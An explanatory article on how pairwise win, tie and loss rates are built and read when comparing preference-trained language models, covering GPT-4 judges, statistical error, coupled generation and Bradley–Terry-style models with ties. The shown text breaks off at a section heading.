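# Pairwise win, tie and loss rates for aligned language models, with GPT-4 judges and human labels

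## What a pairwise comparison of aligned models is

In a pairwise comparison, a judge decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better, or declares a tie. Researchers use these comparisons to evaluate language models trained to follow human preferences. They collect two responses to each prompt in a set and report how often one model wins, ties or loses. The judge's decision on each pair is called a verdict, and the share of comparisons a model wins is its win rate. A model may be compared with another model or with a fixed text, such as a summary that a person wrote.

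In the early studies, people gave the verdicts. Since 2023, researchers have often used another language model, called the judge model, instead. In 2023 and 2024, the judge was usually OpenAI's GPT-4.

### The models under comparison

An "aligned" language model here is one that developers first train to predict large quantities of text, then train further so that people prefer its responses. A model that is aligned in this sense may not be safe or have good values. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

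The further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers and becomes the SFT model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this training objective treats an invented fact and a harmless change of synonym as the same sort of error, and that it rewards copying bad examples along with good ones.

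A reward model is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it to human comparisons, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference counts. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance of preference, wherever on the scale the two numbers lie.

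Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the SFT model, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so developers subtract the penalty $\beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)]$ from its score. This penalty grows as the new model $\pi$ drifts away from the SFT model. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised too hard against an early reward model, its scores became anti-correlated with their labellers' preferences.

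Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the model which best solves the RLHF problem has an implicit reward, $s(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when one compares two responses. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. Putting that reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

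$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big).$$

Pairwise comparisons are therefore used both to train models and to evaluate them. Tables comparing SFT, PPO and DPO are still common. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports GPT-4 win rates of 48.5% for SFT, 57.3% for PPO and 61.2% for DPO on a summarisation task. On a dialogue task, its PPO model had a slightly lower win rate than its SFT model (45.5% against 46.2%), so preference training does not always raise the win rate.

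### The two usual test beds

The summarisation task uses posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a one-line summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The full dataset has about three million posts. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169, keeping only posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that length would affect the judgments less. They also published 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, which later researchers use for training. They did not use the more common news dataset, CNN/DailyMail, partly because their labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its official summary.

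Comparisons on TL;DR usually set a model's summary against the poster's own, which is a modest standard. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave 23% of these reference summaries the top score on a seven-point scale for overall quality. A win rate above 50% therefore means that a model's summary beats a quickly written Reddit summary more often than not.

The dialogue task uses Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two candidate responses at each turn. Those on the helpfulness task asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response, while those on the "red-teaming" task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. They also recorded how strong each preference was and discarded the weakest ones, so the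 data contain no ties.

Evaluations usually compare a model's response with the one the crowdworker chose. Those choices are also noisy, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Some researchers use a different opponent. For example, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares models trained on this data with the instruction-following models they started from.

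### Why compare at all

A program can check the answer to a sum, but a request for relationship advice has no answer key, because many different answers are good and most of the bad ones fail in different ways. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered rule-based checkers for such open-ended questions extremely hard to write, and scores based on similarity to a reference answer ineffective.

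ROUGE, the standard score of that type for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. One of Stiennon and colleagues' examples shows the problem. A 20-year-old asks Reddit for tips before a first-ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach, and says they are nervous and excited. The poster's own summary, which serves as the reference, uses the word "terrified". The RLHF model's summary says "nervous and excited", which is closer to the post but doesn't raise its ROUGE score. The SFT model's summary scores higher for repeating the reference's phrase "going to the beach", though it never mentions that this is a first date.

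When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to pick the better of two summaries from their SFT models, its choice matched their labellers' about 57% of the time. On the better summaries from their RLHF model, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

That leaves judging the responses, either by scoring each one or by comparing them in pairs. Comparisons don't require raters to share a scale. Two raters can agree on which summary is better even if one gives it a 7 and the other a 5. Stiennon and colleagues chose comparisons over ratings for their main data, citing earlier work on dialogue. Zheng and colleagues add that a judge scoring one answer at a time may miss small differences, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. Rafailov and colleagues make a related claim, that relative judgments are often easier to collect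 than expert demonstrations. These claims are reasonable, but they are mostly arguments rather than measurements.

Pairwise comparisons also have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 190 for twenty. A verdict also doesn't show whether the better response was any good. Stiennon and colleagues went back to seven-point ratings for news articles because their models' summaries were about half as long as those of the other systems, which would have made a direct choice hard to interpret.

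### One comparison from start to finish

Rafailov and colleagues print several of their comparisons in full. In one, the prompt is a post on r/loseit, a Reddit forum about losing weight. The poster loves pasta, has heard of a high-fibre brand with just over half the usual calories, and asks what the catch is.

In the DPO model's summary of the post, the poster is trying to cut back on calories, has found a high-fibre pasta that seems a good substitute, and asks whether it is bullshit. In the PPO model's summary, the poster wants to lose weight without giving up pasta and asks whether there is a high-fibre pasta that would allow this.

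A script then shuffles the two summaries, labels them A and B, and places them with the post in a prompt for GPT-4. GPT-4 must write one sentence comparing the summaries, then give the letter of the one that better covers the post's most important points. Here the DPO summary was labeled B, and GPT-4 chose it, writing that it captured the search for a low-calorie pasta "without assuming the need for weight loss". The script looks up which model wrote B and records a win for DPO, or a loss for PPO if the table names PPO first.

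The verdict is defensible, since the question in the PPO summary is about pasta the poster had already found. The judge's stated reason is weaker, given the name of the forum. The table records only the letter the judge chose, not the reason.

### From paid labellers to GPT-4 and its successors

Human comparisons are slow to collect. Stiennon and colleagues recruited labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, trained them, gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work throughout. The training set alone took thousands of hours to label. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). In the study, people preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times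 its size.

Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, the Vicuna Team (2023) used it as a judge to compare their open chatbot, Vicuna, with ChatGPT. They wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help, put both chatbots' answers to each question into one prompt, and had GPT-4 score each answer out of ten. Vicuna's scores totalled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, which is the source of the claim that Vicuna had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Counting wins, ties and losses by question shows a larger gap, because GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal or better on only 45% of the questions and ChatGPT won the other 55%. The team called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code.

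Several of the same people followed it up in the paper by Zheng and colleagues, which popularised the name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). In that paper, GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. In the same year, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge on the TL;DR and Helpful and Harmless data, and supported the choice with a small human study. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses close variants of their prompts for both dialogue and Reddit summaries.

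Nobody can now rerun the 2023 comparisons with the original judge through OpenAI's standard service. Rafailov and colleagues used gpt-4-0314, which OpenAI shut down on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that OpenAI shut down both GPT-4 Turbo and the next version of GPT-4 on 23 October. Many researchers had adopted a later model, GPT-4o, as a replacement, but OpenAI plans to shut down its remaining dated versions on 14 January 2027. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) still reports a "GPT-4 win rate" on both test beds, although its judge was GPT-4o.

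No single model has replaced GPT-4 as the judge. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data-science work, checks GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro against human votes. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 and two smaller open models as judges, but leaves GPT-5.1 out of some comparisons to save money. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) uses GLM-5.1, partly because it belongs to a different family from the models under test and so is less likely to favour their style. *SAW* (2026) uses a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on TL;DR summaries, to give scores rather than verdicts. Some papers still use older judges. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (November 2026) relies on JudgeLM-13B, a model built for judging, with GPT-4o as a second judge.

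### Two difficulties

A judge model's verdict may depend on the order of the responses. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer when it came first, but preferred Vicuna's when they swapped the two. They called this position bias, and some newer judges still have it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models and found almost no position bias in some and a strong effect in others. If a researcher always puts the same model's response first, this bias skews the win rate.

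The other difficulty is that a judge model may not share human preferences, even when order makes no difference. With a simply worded prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than Rafailov and colleagues' human raters did. GPT-4 can also be wrong. One of their dialogue prompts asks for 7 plus 2. The DPO model rambled but answered nine. GPT-4 preferred "11", the response the crowdworker had chosen, and called it "direct and accurate", so the judge model and the human label were both wrong.

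## How a win, tie and loss table is built and read

Each row of a win, tie and loss table summarises a set of comparisons like the one about pasta. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) contains a table small enough to recompute by hand. It compares models trained using the paper's method, HC-RLHF, with models trained using the earlier method from *Safe RLHF* (2023).

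Both methods make a model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit. A second learned model scores harmfulness. HC-RLHF applies a stricter limit during training, then returns the model only if a statistical test on held-out prompts shows, with high confidence, that it meets the original limit.

### From prompts to percentages

Chittepu and colleagues took their prompts from the Safe RLHF code repository. The prompts cover eight subjects, including crime, privacy and insults, and each model responded to every prompt.

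The judge then had to score both responses from 1 to 10 on harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, giving priority to harmlessness. Equal scores presumably counted as a tie, which would help explain the table's many ties. The main text names GPT-4 as the judge, but an appendix names gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The researchers also randomized the order of the two responses so that position bias would not always help the same model.

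The last step is to count each type of verdict and divide by the number of comparisons. For the models trained from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the row for HC-RLHF against Safe-RLHF is 20.48% / 44.58% / 34.94%.

The table's caption gives two conflicting orders for these numbers. It first lists them as lose, tie, win, then describes the cells as showing how often the row model "wins, ties, or loses". The first order must be right, because the text reports that HC-RLHF had the higher win rate, and the second would make it the weaker model.

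The paper doesn't give the number of prompts, but it is probably 83, the smallest number that can produce 20.48%. Out of 83, 17 losses, 37 ties and 29 wins match all three percentages, and the other five rows for these prompts also fit. A multiple such as 166 would fit too, but only if all eighteen counts in the six rows happened to be even.

Sometimes there are fewer verdicts than prompts. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models compare responses in 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of its 10,000 judging requests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 39, so Han and Kim left the affected battles out of those judges' results. Leaving out so few hardly matters. But if a judge often refused dangerous prompts, a harmlessness table would lose the prompts that matter most.

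Other papers lay out their tables differently. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) prints pairs such as (83.7%, 3.1%) for wins and losses, so the reader has to infer that the other 13.2% were ties. *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) gives only a win rate, such as 0.615 ± 0.06. That figure is an average over the other methods in the table, so adding a weak method would raise it. With about 12,000 test samples, the standard error from sampling would be under half a percentage point, so the ± 0.06 probably shows how much the win rate varies between opponents.

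### Four summaries of one row

Let $w$, $t$ and $l$ be the shares of wins, ties and losses, so that $w + t + l = 1$. Researchers reduce them to a single number in four common ways.

| Summary | Formula | HC-RLHF against Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | $w$ | 34.9% |
| Half-credit score | $w + t/2$ | 57.2% |
| Tie-excluded win rate | $w/(w+l)$ | 63.0% |
| Net win rate | $w - l$ | +14.5 points |

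All four summaries come from the same 83 verdicts. HC-RLHF won more often than it lost, but its win rate of 34.9% looks like a defeat because 44.6% of the comparisons were ties. With that many ties, two equally good models would each have a win rate of 27.7%. For the other three summaries, the value that means "no difference" doesn't depend on ties. It is 50% for the half-credit score and the tie-excluded win rate, and zero for the net win rate.

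The half-credit score and the net win rate $d = w - l$ carry the same information, since

$$w + \tfrac{t}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + d).$$

The tie-excluded win rate depends on the tie rate as well:

$$\frac{w}{w+l} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{1-t}\right).$$

For the same net win rate, more ties push the tie-excluded win rate further from 50%. A model that wins two comparisons, loses none and ties the other 98 has a tie-excluded win rate of 100% and a net win rate of 2 percentage points.

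Papers use different names for these summaries. Han and Kim call the half-credit score the "win rate", as do Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. A reader who sees "win rate: 57%" therefore has to check how the paper counted ties. If a paper reports the numbers of wins, ties and losses, the reader can compute any of the four summaries.

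### How much of the lead could be chance

Another 83 prompts of the same kind would have given somewhat different counts. To estimate how different, score each comparison as $X = 1$ for a win, 0 for a tie and $-1$ for a loss. The net win rate is the average of these scores. The expected value of $X$ is $w - l$, and the expected value of $X^2$ is $w + l$, because $X^2$ equals 1 unless the verdict is a tie. The variance of one comparison is therefore $w + l - (w-l)^2$, and the standard error of the average over $n$ independent prompts is

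$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w-l)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.554 - 0.021}{83}} \approx 0.080.$$

The net win rate is 14.5 points, with a standard error of about 8. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −1.3 to +30.2 points. The half-credit score has half the standard error, about 4 points, and an interval from 49.4% to 65.1%. Both intervals just include the value for no difference, which is 0 points for the net win rate and 50% for the half-credit score.

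An exact sign test avoids the normal approximation behind these intervals. It sets the ties aside and asks how often a fair coin, tossed 46 times, would give a split at least as uneven as 29 to 17 in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=29}^{46}\binom{46}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{46} \approx 0.10.$$

A split at least this uneven would happen about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to win a decided comparison. HC-RLHF would have needed 31 wins against 15 losses to reach the conventional 0.05 threshold. The row favours HC-RLHF but is still consistent with no difference between the models. The sign test is still common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, uses the exact two-sided version, excluding ties, to compare judges' accuracy.

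With so few prompts, the choice of method can matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually too small on small test sets. A popular alternative is the bootstrap, which estimates how much the result varies by repeatedly resampling the data. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly all settings with fewer than 100 items. For paired yes-or-no data, which are structured like wins, ties and losses, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval. It adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss before applying the formula above, which here gives −1.6 to +29.8 points. For significance, Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test, a slightly less strict sign test, which gives a $p$-value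 of 0.08. All the methods lead to the same conclusion for this row.

The paper's other results support HC-RLHF more strongly than this row does. On 100 randomly chosen test prompts, the same HC-RLHF model won 57 comparisons on helpfulness and lost 29. That net win rate of 28 points, with a standard error of about 9, is unlikely to be due to chance. The harmlessness result is less clear, with 49 wins and 33 losses. HC-RLHF is ahead in all six of the paper's direct comparisons between the two methods, including those using models trained from LLaMA3.2-3B, another small open model. These comparisons aren't independent, because they share models and prompts.

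The standard error doesn't cover every source of error. Training the models again from another random seed might give different results, and using more prompts wouldn't correct a judge with the wrong preferences. In Han and Kim's study, for example, GPT-6 Luna did not reliably match the direction of the human votes on 16 of 23 pairs of systems at any sample size they tried, up to 100 verdicts.

### How many prompts are enough

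If the true rates were those in the HC-RLHF row, a researcher would need about 200 prompts for an 80% chance of a significant two-sided result. Smaller differences need far more prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that, for the same 80% chance, a one-sided sign test needs 67 decided comparisons if a model truly wins 65% of them, 153 if it wins 60%, and 617 if it wins 55%. Ties don't count towards these totals, so the number of prompts has to be larger.

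Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of systems whose half-credit scores from human votes were at least 10 points away from 50%. They drew repeated samples of the votes and checked how often each sample favoured the same system as the full set. For 15 of the pairs, samples of 25 votes favoured the same system at least 95% of the time. Seven more pairs needed 50 votes and one needed 100. A few dozen prompts can therefore identify a much better model, but they can't show which of two versions of the same method is better.

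Recording how strong each preference is can reduce the number of prompts needed a little. The judges in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study distinguished clear wins from slight ones. In a simulation of the 55% case, a test that uses this information needed 930 prompts, while the sign test needed 1,143.

### Temperature and repeated labels

Language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same model can answer a prompt well on one run and badly on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common.

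Temperature can change the win rate. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that higher temperatures slightly improved results on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each model with a fixed opponent. At a temperature of 1.5, the models did poorly on mathematics and coding but still did relatively well on open-ended instructions. A row therefore describes two models at particular settings. If a paper runs one model at its best temperature and the other at a default, part of the difference may come from the settings.

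Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between prompts from the variation between a model's responses to the same prompt. If each model writes $k$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, and the researcher compares them in $k$ separate pairs and averages the scores for each prompt, the variance of the result is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{k}\right).$$

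Extra responses shrink only the second term, the variation between responses. Wang found that this term was usually the larger one in model comparisons on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, so averaging several responses could make small differences much easier to detect. The same may hold for pairwise verdicts, but Wang's measurements don't show it. Lowering the temperature also reduces this variation, but unlike averaging over more responses, it changes the average that the researcher is trying to estimate.

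When a pair of responses has several labels, analysts should average the labels for each prompt first and base the standard error on the number of prompts, not the number of labels. Suppose Chittepu and colleagues had collected five identical verdicts on each of their 83 pairs. They would have had 145 wins and 85 losses, and a sign test on those counts would have given a $p$-value below 0.001, although they would have learned nothing new about the models.

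Repeated verdicts from the same judge tend to agree. Han and Kim judged 500 battles three times with each judge. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times in every battle, and GPT-6 Luna, the least consistent judge, did so in 81%. Labels from different people vary more and so add more information, but the result depends on how they are combined. If each person independently prefers model A with probability 60%, model A's expected win rate is 60% when the votes are averaged and 64.8% when the majority of three votes decides.

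### Why rows with different tie rates don't compare

Chittepu and colleagues ran the same comparison on the same 83 prompts with the models trained from LLaMA3.2-3B.

| Base model | Lose | Tie | Win | Half-credit | Tie-excluded | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.5% | 44.6% | 34.9% | 57.2% | 63.0% | +14.5 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 16.9% | 55.4% | 27.7% | 55.4% | 62.2% | +10.8 |

HC-RLHF seems to have done 7 points better with Qwen than with LLaMA by win rate, but the gap is less than a point when ties are excluded. Most of the difference in win rates comes from the extra ties with LLaMA, and the difference between the two net win rates is well within sampling error.

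Ties can cause win rate and net win rate (wins minus losses) to rank two models in opposite orders. A model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 60% and loses 10% has a lower win rate than one that wins 55% and loses 45%, but its net win rate is twice as high (20 points against 10).

The tie rate between two models depends on the judge, the prompts and the judging instructions. On the same Chatbot Arena battles, Han and Kim's judges had tie rates from 11.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 22.1% for GPT-6 Luna. These rates count a battle as a tie if swapping the order of the answers changed the winner. The two Qwen models tied on 44.6% of the safety prompts, but on only 14% of the 100 test prompts when the judge scored helpfulness and 18% when it scored harmlessness. The half-credit score and net win rate are less sensitive to ties than the plain win rate. But they don't make rows with different tie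 rates equivalent, because a judge that calls more close contests ties also changes the number of wins and losses.

### Why the opponent matters

Subtracting two models' net win rates against a third model doesn't reliably give the net win rate between the two. Chittepu and colleagues' table shows this because it compares HC-RLHF and Safe-RLHF both with each other and with an SFT model. With Qwen, HC-RLHF had a net win rate of 73.5 points against the SFT model and Safe-RLHF had 43.4. The difference is about 30 points, roughly twice HC-RLHF's 14.5-point lead in the direct comparison. With LLaMA, the subtraction gives 8.4 points and the direct comparison 10.8. Sampling error explains some of the mismatch, but the two methods can disagree even when win rates are measured perfectly.

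A judge's preferences may also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that this makes rankings highly sensitive to which model is used as the fixed opponent. The paper recommends a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, and this method produced rankings that agreed better with human ones.

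Using one fixed opponent takes far fewer comparisons than a full round robin, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied how to choose that opponent. They used each of 22 models in turn as the opponent on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 750 prompts, and compared the resulting rankings with those from a full round robin. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B gave the best match (0.957) and OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, gave the worst (0.818). Very weak opponents also gave poor matches.

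A table in which every model loses heavily to the same opponent may reveal little about which of them is best. The o3 model beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which they all lose doesn't help rank them. On average, two models got different verdicts against o3 on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% against the smaller o3 Mini. For two models that split the prompts with different verdicts 55 to 45, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that a researcher would need 1,372 prompts with o3 as the opponent and 1,012 with the best choice of opponent, both more than the benchmark contains.

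### Coupled generation

The way a researcher draws the random numbers used to sample responses can change the tie rate, even when the models, prompts, judge and temperature stay the same. Normally each model samples its response independently, so a model and an exact copy of it would often give different responses, and the judge would declare winners and losers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving both models the same random numbers instead.

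The sampler draws a random number for each possible next token, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. In coupled generation, both models use the same random numbers at every step. Two identical models then give the same response, and similar models often choose the same tokens. Coupling changes how the two models' responses pair up, but each model's responses are as varied as they would be without it.

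Corvelo Benz and colleagues work out the effect for a prompt with two possible one-token responses, one better than the other. Suppose the stronger model gives the better response with probability $p'$ and the weaker model with probability $p$. Under independent generation, the stronger model wins with probability $p'(1-p)$ and loses with probability $p(1-p')$. Under coupled generation, whenever the weaker model gives the better response, the stronger one does too. The stronger model therefore wins with probability $p' - p$ and never loses. With $p' = 0.5$ and $p = 0.4$, the results for the stronger model are:

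| Generation | Win | Tie | Loss | Half-credit | Tie-excluded | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 50% | 20% | 55% | 60% | +10 |
| Coupled | 10% | 90% | 0% | 55% | 100% | +10 |

The models are equally good in both rows, but the win rate falls by two thirds and the tie-excluded win rate rises to 100%. The net win rate and half-credit score don't change, and they become easier to measure because the variance of a single comparison, from the standard error formula, falls from 0.49 to 0.09.

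Coupling can change the ranking of three or more models. In an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues with three models and two prompts, the model with the lowest average win rate under independent generation has the highest under coupled generation. The reversal happens because average win rate counts a tie the same as a loss. Ranked by average net win rate, the three models keep the same order under both methods. This agreement is guaranteed only when each prompt has two possible responses, so an experiment is needed to check whether it holds for longer responses.

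The experiment compared six versions of Meta's Llama models on 500 questions from Chatbot Arena users, with ten random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. Three of the six were compressed copies of the 8-billion-parameter model. The 8-bit copy had 24% more ties with the original model under coupled generation than under independent generation, and 11% and 15% more with the other two copies. Win rates generally fell. Under independent generation, the original and its 8-bit copy had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%, too close to separate, so they shared first place. Under coupled generation, these rates fell to 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone.

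Coupling should help most with closely related models, such as an SFT model and the RLHF or DPO models trained from it. In tests on ordinary benchmarks, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples for similar models, but saw essentially no benefit for very different ones. The models must also share a token vocabulary, and the researcher needs access to their next-token probabilities. Companies don't usually provide these in full for proprietary models.

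## Ranking several models when some verdicts are ties

The simplest way to rank several models from their pairwise wins, ties and losses is to average each model's results. This works if every model faces the same opponents equally often, but on a site such as Chatbot Arena, some models face weaker opponents than others. Researchers therefore usually fit a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents.

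### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual method is the same Bradley–Terry model that developers use for reward models, except that each language model gets one score for all prompts. If model $i$ has score $s_i$ and strength $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$, the probability that it beats model $j$ becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The odds of a win are therefore $\pi_i/\pi_j$, and odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B beats C 70% of the time (odds of 2.33), A should beat C with odds of 3.5, or 78% of the time. The formula can predict results for pairs that were never compared. Leaderboards often convert the scores to the scale of Elo, the chess rating system, on which a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

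Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces the method to Zermelo in 1929, well before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The best scores are those that make the observed verdicts most probable. At those scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j},$$

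where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$. A program starts from a guess and adjusts the strengths until they settle.

This method works only if a chain of wins leads from every model to every other. A model that wins all its comparisons, for example, gets an infinite score. Newman fixes this by giving each competitor one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent.

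### Dropping ties or splitting them

The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. Researchers can drop the ties, or count each one as half a win for both models, as in the half-credit score. The choice can change the gaps between models. Suppose a judge compares three models on 60 prompts:

| Pair | Win | Tie | Loss | Odds without ties | Odds with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 24 | 24 | 12 | 2 | 1.5 |
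| B against C | 40 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| A against C | 40 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 |

These invented numbers fit the formula exactly whether ties are dropped or given half credit, since 2 × 2 = 4 and 1.5 × 2 = 3. When ties are dropped, A leads B by ln 2 = 0.69, and B leads C by the same amount. When ties get half credit, B still leads C by 0.69, but A's lead over B shrinks to ln 1.5 = 0.41 because A and B tied on 40% of the prompts.

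Both sets of scores describe the data correctly, but they measure different things. The scores that leave out ties predict that A will win 67% of its decided comparisons with B. The scores that give half credit for ties predict that A's wins plus half its ties will equal 60% of all its comparisons with B. Dropping ties also gives less weight to pairs that tie often. Here, A and B keep only 36 of their 60 comparisons, while B and C keep all 60.

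### Two models that include ties

In 1967, Rao and Kupper proposed a formula with a separate probability for ties, and Davidson proposed another in 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the different assumptions behind the two formulas.

Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't detect small differences. In their model, a judge perceives the gap between two scores with some random error, and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold $\alpha$. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, this gives

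$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \theta\pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i + \theta\pi_j)(\pi_j + \theta\pi_i)}.$$

Davidson started from a rule about choice instead. The ratio of $i$'s wins to $j$'s wins should equal $\pi_i/\pi_j$, however often the two tie. Davidson also assumed that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product). If $g = \sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$ is the geometric mean of the two strengths, these assumptions together give

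$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j + 2\nu g}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu g}{\pi_i + \pi_j + 2\nu g}.$$

Setting $\theta = 1$ in the Rao–Kupper model or $\nu = 0$ in the Davidson model removes ties and restores the Bradley–Terry formula. For two equally strong models, the odds of a tie are $(\theta - 1)/2$ under Rao–Kupper and $\nu$ under Davidson.

In both formulas, ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows, but at different rates. Suppose equal models tie 20% of the time, so that $\theta = 1.5$ and $\nu = 0.25$. If one model is four times as strong as the other, the predictions are:

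| Formula | Win | Tie | Loss | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 72.7% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 5.1 |
| Davidson | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.0 |

Davidson's rule can rate a winner as stronger when the same score includes draws, which is odd because many draws would normally suggest that two players are close. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) gives an example from chess, where a draw is worth half a point. If one player beats another 48 to 24 with no draws, the rule rates the winner as twice as strong as the loser. If the same score comes from 32 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, it rates the winner as four times as strong.

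Edwards would estimate the strengths first, giving half credit for draws, and then estimate how common draws are. The objection matters most to readers comparing gaps between tables with different tie rates. It doesn't make Davidson's predictions wrong, since for a single pair they match the observed wins, draws and losses exactly.

The method of handling ties affects the order of the models less than the gaps between them. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, Davidson's method and the Bradley–Terry model with half credit both rank the models by their total half-credit scores. Rao–Kupper doesn't always give that ranking, as Edwards notes.

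### Modelling the ties in Chatbot Arena

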